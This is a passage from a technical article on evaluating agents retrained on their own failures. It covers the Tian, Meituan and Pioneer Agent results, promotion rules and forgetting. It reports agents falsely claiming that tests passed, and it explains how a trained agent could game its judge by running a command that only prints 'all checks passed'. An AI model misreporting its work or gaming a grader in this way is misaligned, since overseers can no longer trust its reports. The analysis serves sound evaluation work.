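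Testing corrections with branch rollouts adds two more pass rates. Suppose the developers can restore the machine for half of the 210 accepted corrections, and 60% of those improve the agent's results. That leaves 63 corrections and raises the staff time per correction to 6.7 hours, even though machines do the extra work. The 105 tests also require 3,360 continuations, at 32 per test.

If a program replays the 400 confirmed failures before anyone reads them, and half can be restored, people have to read only 200. They then need 262.5 hours to obtain the same 63 corrections, or 4.2 hours per correction. They can still correct some of the other 200 failures as text, without a rollout.

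## Whether the retrained agent stops making the error

After retraining, developers need separate tests to check whether the agent avoids the error at the prefix they corrected, whether it avoids the error at prefixes it has never seen, and whether it still does everything else as well as before.

| Question | Test for the photo-library agent | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same prefix | Sample step 3 from h_2 again | The model may have memorised this case |
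| Unseen prefixes | Use new folders, and other tasks where a shared name proves nothing, such as merging customer records | The model may now ignore names even when the user asks for matching names |
| Everything else | Run tasks that have nothing to do with duplicates | The chosen tasks may miss the skill that got worse |

The model can pass the first test just by memorising that this request calls for `sha256sum`. Failing is more informative, since it means training did not work even on the case it used. Developers also need several samples, because a model that matched by name half the time before training would pass a single retry half the time even if training changed nothing.

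The unseen prefixes should include some where the old action is right. For example, if a user asks which file names appear in both folders, the agent should compare names. If it computes checksums instead, it has learned the correction too broadly.

### Error rates on new prefixes

Tian and colleagues ran the second test on the agent they trained with MiRL. For each of four error types, they took 20 new prefixes where the original model had made the error, sampled the next steps 16 times from each, and had two language models judge whether the error recurred.

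After retraining, the agent repeated its errors 43% to 57% less often on average across four error types, depending on which model judged the samples. False claims about tests fell from 26.7% of samples to 8.1% as judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 29.8% to 11.7% as judged by Qwen3.8-27B. Retrying a command without fixing the cause and failing to produce a runnable command also became less frequent under both judges. The fourth error, printing a binary file as text, was already rare, at about 4% of samples before retraining and about 5% after.

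The "before" figures come from resampling the original model at the same prefixes. The model had made a false claim at every prefix in the logs, but it repeated the claim in less than a third of the new samples. If the researchers had treated the logged errors as a 100% error rate and compared that with one retry per prefix by the retrained model, they would have seen an apparent improvement of about 70 percentage points even if retraining had changed nothing.

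The agent makes false claims much less often after training, but it still makes some. If a run contained three points as risky as these test prefixes, with independent outcomes, then by Gemini's figures the chance of at least one false claim would fall from 61% to 22%.

Each rate is less precise than 320 samples would suggest, because samples from the same prefix resemble one another. In the extreme case, the model would always err at 5 of the 20 prefixes and never at the other 15, for a rate of 25%. Another draw of 20 prefixes could easily contain 3 or 8 prefixes where the model always errs, giving 15% or 40%. Using the same prefixes before and after training makes the comparison more reliable than either rate alone.

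All the test prefixes are also places where the old model went wrong, and the new model may make its mistakes elsewhere. Developers who tested only the errors they had tried to correct would miss a change like TMax-4B's new tendency to print binary files. They would find it by repeating the search for errors on the new model's own runs.

### Why one judge should have no part in training

MiRL trained its agent on Gemini's verdicts, so the agent could have learned to pass Gemini's checks without correcting the error. For example, it might run a command that only prints "all checks passed" before claiming that the tests succeeded. If Gemini accepted this, the agent's measured error rate would fall even though it still wasn't testing anything. A judge that wasn't used to train the agent is less likely to have the same weakness.

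False claims fell by almost the same amount under both judges, 18.6 points for Gemini and 18.1 for Qwen. If the agent had mainly been exploiting Gemini's weaknesses, the fall should have been much larger under Gemini. Qwen gave no rewards, but it isn't fully independent, because it had flagged the original errors and written the corrections that kept those runs going. The two judges may also share blind spots. For false claims about tests, a program could check whether the agent ran any test before making the claim, and a person could read a sample of the cases both judges accepted.

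Comparing the two judges also gives a rough idea of the measurement error. TMax-4B was trained without a judge, so it could not have learned either one's preferences. Its rate of retrying failed commands was lower than the original model's when Gemini was the judge, but higher when Qwen was (35.2%, up from 29.7%). A five-point change under a single judge is therefore weak evidence of a real change.

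### Six versions of Meituan's agent

Jiang and colleagues tracked their customer-service agent through five rounds of correction. They trained the first version, V0, to imitate past conversations handled mostly by GPT-5.4, the model Meituan wanted to replace. Each later version added one round of self-distillation on the previous version's failures. They tested all six versions on the same 559 simulated conversations and used the inspection procedure described earlier to look for failures.

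| Version | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed failures | Combined score | Customer satisfaction compared with the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 points |
| V1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 points |
| V2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 points |
| V3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 points |
| V4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 points |
| V5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 points |
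| GPT-5.4 | 96.80% | 4.60% | 96.10 | |

Confirmed failures fell from about 36 cases to 11, too large a drop to attribute to chance in the choice of cases. Nearly all of the drop came in the first and last rounds. The count stayed between about 23 and 26 from V1 to V4, so neither the increase at V2 nor the decreases between V2 and V4 clearly show that the agent got worse or better. V5's result probably makes it look slightly better than it is, because the same cases were used to choose it from four candidates.

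The share of cases passed rose until V3, then fell by 0.13 points at V4 and by 1.07 at V5. V5 still passes more cases than V0, but fewer than the incumbent.

These figures mainly measure how well the agent does its whole job, which is the third question. The failure rate combines every kind of failure, so it can't show whether a particular corrected error still occurs. V5 could have stopped making one error entirely while making another more often.

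Jiang and colleagues list further limitations. They haven't measured how closely the simulator matches real service in customer behaviour, conversation length, tool use or types of failure. The failure rate excludes any failure the screening misses, and they haven't reported checking the screening against human reviewers in the languages the agent serves. They published the offline results without confidence intervals. They also fixed faults in the harness (the software around the model) between versions, which may explain some of the trend.

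Meituan evaluated its own system. Most of the researchers work for the company, and the same team developed both the agent and the tests.

### What customers' ratings add

Each version also served real customers for one to two weeks, while the incumbent handled the rest of the traffic. Satisfaction is the share of ratings with four or five stars. Comparing the two models over the same period removes most of the effect of changing traffic. Harness repairs reached both models at once, so Jiang and colleagues consider the comparison unaffected by them. That holds only if each repair helped both models equally. A repair that helped the smaller model more would narrow the gap without any retraining.

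V0 scored 4.57 points below the incumbent, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). V4 and V5 did not differ significantly from the incumbent (p = 0.85 and p = 0.47). Jiang and colleagues conclude that the agent has reached parity, but a non-significant difference doesn't show that two models are equally good. The p-values imply approximate 95% intervals of −3 to +4 points for V4 and −3 to +6 for V5, so V5 could be anywhere from three points worse than the incumbent to six points better.

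The improvement over the whole series is uncertain too. V5's gap is 6.3 points better than V0's, with a standard error of roughly 3.2, so the change is right at the usual threshold for significance. Ratings were especially scarce in the early periods.

An average can also hide losses on some kinds of request. In V5's period, satisfaction was 5.87 points above the incumbent's for complaints about food quality and 4.33 above it for late deliveries, but 3.29 points below it for refunds and compensation. These figures each rest on few ratings, so they are better for deciding which conversations to inspect next than for concluding that V5 handles refunds worse.

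### How the promotion rule works

A new version replaces the deployed one only if its combined score is at least as high. The score is

S = ½ [A + (100 − R)],

where A is the percentage of simulated cases passed and R is the percentage with a confirmed failure. An online comparison with the incumbent must then confirm the result, and a person has to approve the release.

Selecting by the combined score avoids choosing the DPO model that handed customers straight to staff, which a rule based on failures alone would have chosen. That model's failure rate was slightly lower than V5's, but it passed so few cases that its combined score was only 56.61. The problem is also visible in the number of failures per 100 cases passed, which was about 12 for DPO and 2 for V5.

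However, with the average, a gain on one measure can offset a loss on the other. V5 replaced V4 even though its pass rate was 1.07 points lower, because its failure rate was 2.14 points lower. This loss is limited because the failure rate can't fall below zero. V4's failure rate was 4.11%, so a candidate with no confirmed failures could have replaced it with a pass rate up to 4.11 points lower, or about 23 fewer of the 559 cases.

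Whether such a trade is acceptable depends on the cases, but the formula gives a refund that never arrives the same weight as a reply in the wrong tone. Developers could set a minimum for each measure. They could also read every conversation that changed from a pass to a failure, because a net loss of 6 cases might mean that 6 got worse and none improved, or that 26 got worse and 20 improved. Running the same model several times would show how many cases change by chance.

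A candidate that is no better than the deployed version would meet the rule's score requirement by chance about half the time. If the cases are independent, the difference between two versions' combined scores has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points. The five promotions each raised the score by between 0.11 and 1.10 points, so no single rise is convincing evidence of improvement, but the total rise of 2.78 points is.

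The online comparison is meant to catch problems the simulator misses, but the rule sets no numerical threshold for it. V1's combined score was 1.1 points higher than V0's, but its satisfaction gap widened from 4.57 points to 8.02. Jiang and colleagues still trained V2 from V1. The wider gap may have been due to chance, since there were so few ratings, but their decision would be easier to judge if the rule had stated in advance how many ratings to collect and how large a deficit to tolerate.

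### Pioneer Agent's results

Atreja and colleagues tested Pioneer Agent, their system for retraining small models, on single-turn tasks. They report that it raised accuracy at sorting requests into 30 categories from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the two percentages are shares of different sets of requests. The original model correctly sorted 84.9% of all 2,999 requests, while the retrained model correctly sorted 99.3% (450) of the 453 that the original got wrong.

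The training data included corrected versions of those errors, so the 99.3% mostly measures whether the model stops making errors it was trained to correct. Training on 300 of the errors and testing on the other 153 would have given a better idea of how the model handles new requests.

They also retested a random sample of 198 of the 2,546 requests that the original model had sorted correctly, and the new model got 197 right. This is encouraging, but the true error rate on those 2,546 requests could still be as high as 2.8%, or about 70 requests.

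In another test, the system raised the F1 score for finding names of people, places and organisations from 0.345 to 0.810. But it also switched to a larger model and required much higher confidence before reporting a name, so retraining on failures explains only part of that gain.

The synthetic logs provide a better test of performance on unseen inputs. Atreja and colleagues added three batches of logs, each with a larger share of harmful examples than the last, and kept 30% of each batch for testing. They compared Pioneer Agent with retraining on all the logs, unfiltered. The table covers the five tasks with right or wrong answers and leaves out two summarisation tasks.

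| Task and model | Pioneer Agent, first and best version | Unfiltered retraining, first and last version | Gap at the start | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (Qwen3-8B) | 75.9%, 81.2% | 71.6%, 64.7% | 4.3 | 16.5 |
| Maths (Llama 3.2-3B) | 27.8%, 34.8% | 19.8%, 14.5% | 8.0 | 20.3 |
| Science questions (Llama 3.2-3B) | 74.2%, 78.4% | 52.9%, 55.8% | 21.3 | 22.6 |
| Trivia (Llama 3.2-3B) | 73.5%, 76.1% | 34.0%, 33.1% | 39.5 | 43.0 |
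| Programming (Qwen3-8B) | 89.0%, 90.3% | 74.4%, 72.5% | 14.6 | 17.8 |

Atreja and colleagues describe unfiltered retraining as degrading by up to 43 points. That number is the final gap between filtered and unfiltered retraining on trivia, and 39.5 points of it existed before either method received a harmful example. Unfiltered retraining lost only 0.9 points on trivia and improved on science questions. The maths results are the clearest evidence that filtering helps, because the gap there grew by about 12 points with both models.

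Pioneer Agent's scores can't fall in this experiment because the system reverts to the previous version whenever retraining lowers them. For this to hold on the reported test, the system must use that same test to decide when to revert, which makes the best scores slightly too high.

### Whether old errors return

Training on new failures can erase something the model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. After many rounds of retraining, an agent may repeat errors that developers corrected months before.

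Atreja and colleagues saw signs of such interference. To fix the last request-sorting errors, the system added 17 examples and retrained the model. Accuracy on the original 453 errors fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, about four more mistakes, so the system went back to the earlier model. Randomness in training could also explain those four mistakes. When the system trained a spam filter, corrections for missed spam repeatedly made the filter reject legitimate messages, which the next round had to fix. They found that performance generally improved for two to four rounds, then declined as the model fitted increasingly narrow sets of examples.

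They use three safeguards. When they fine-tune a model again, they add a 10–20% sample of its earlier training data to the new dataset. A candidate may get at most two previously correct answers wrong, and it must also meet that limit on the previous version's test set.

These safeguards still leave gaps. Losing two answers per round could add up to ten over five rounds, and an error corrected in the first round may drop out of the tests by the third. Training restarts from the base model each time, so an earlier correction survives only if the new training data cover it again. Keeping just 10–20% of the old examples therefore seems risky, although the system in the synthetic-log experiment trained on all the filtered data it had accumulated.

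Jiang and colleagues name forgetting as a risk but do not measure it separately. They report a single failure rate, so readers can't tell whether an old error has returned or a new one has appeared. Tian and colleagues trained in a single round, so their results provide no evidence about repeated updates.

A direct test would hold out some prefixes from training for every corrected error and run each new version of the agent on all the held-out prefixes. The repeat rates below are invented.

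| Error | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pictures by name (corrected in round 1) | 60% | 12% | 14% | 26% |
| False claims about tests (corrected in round 2) | 30% | 31% | 9% | 10% |
| Overwriting files without a backup (corrected in round 3) | 25% | 24% | 26% | 7% |
| Average | 38% | 22% | 16% | 14% |

The average improves every round, but the agent matches by name more than twice as often after round 3 as after round 1. Developers could add some of the first round's corrections to the next training set, keeping the test prefixes out of it. Checking all three errors takes 960 samples per version, with 20 prefixes per error and 16 samples from each prefix. Most samples need only a few steps, so the check requires far less computation than 960 complete tasks.
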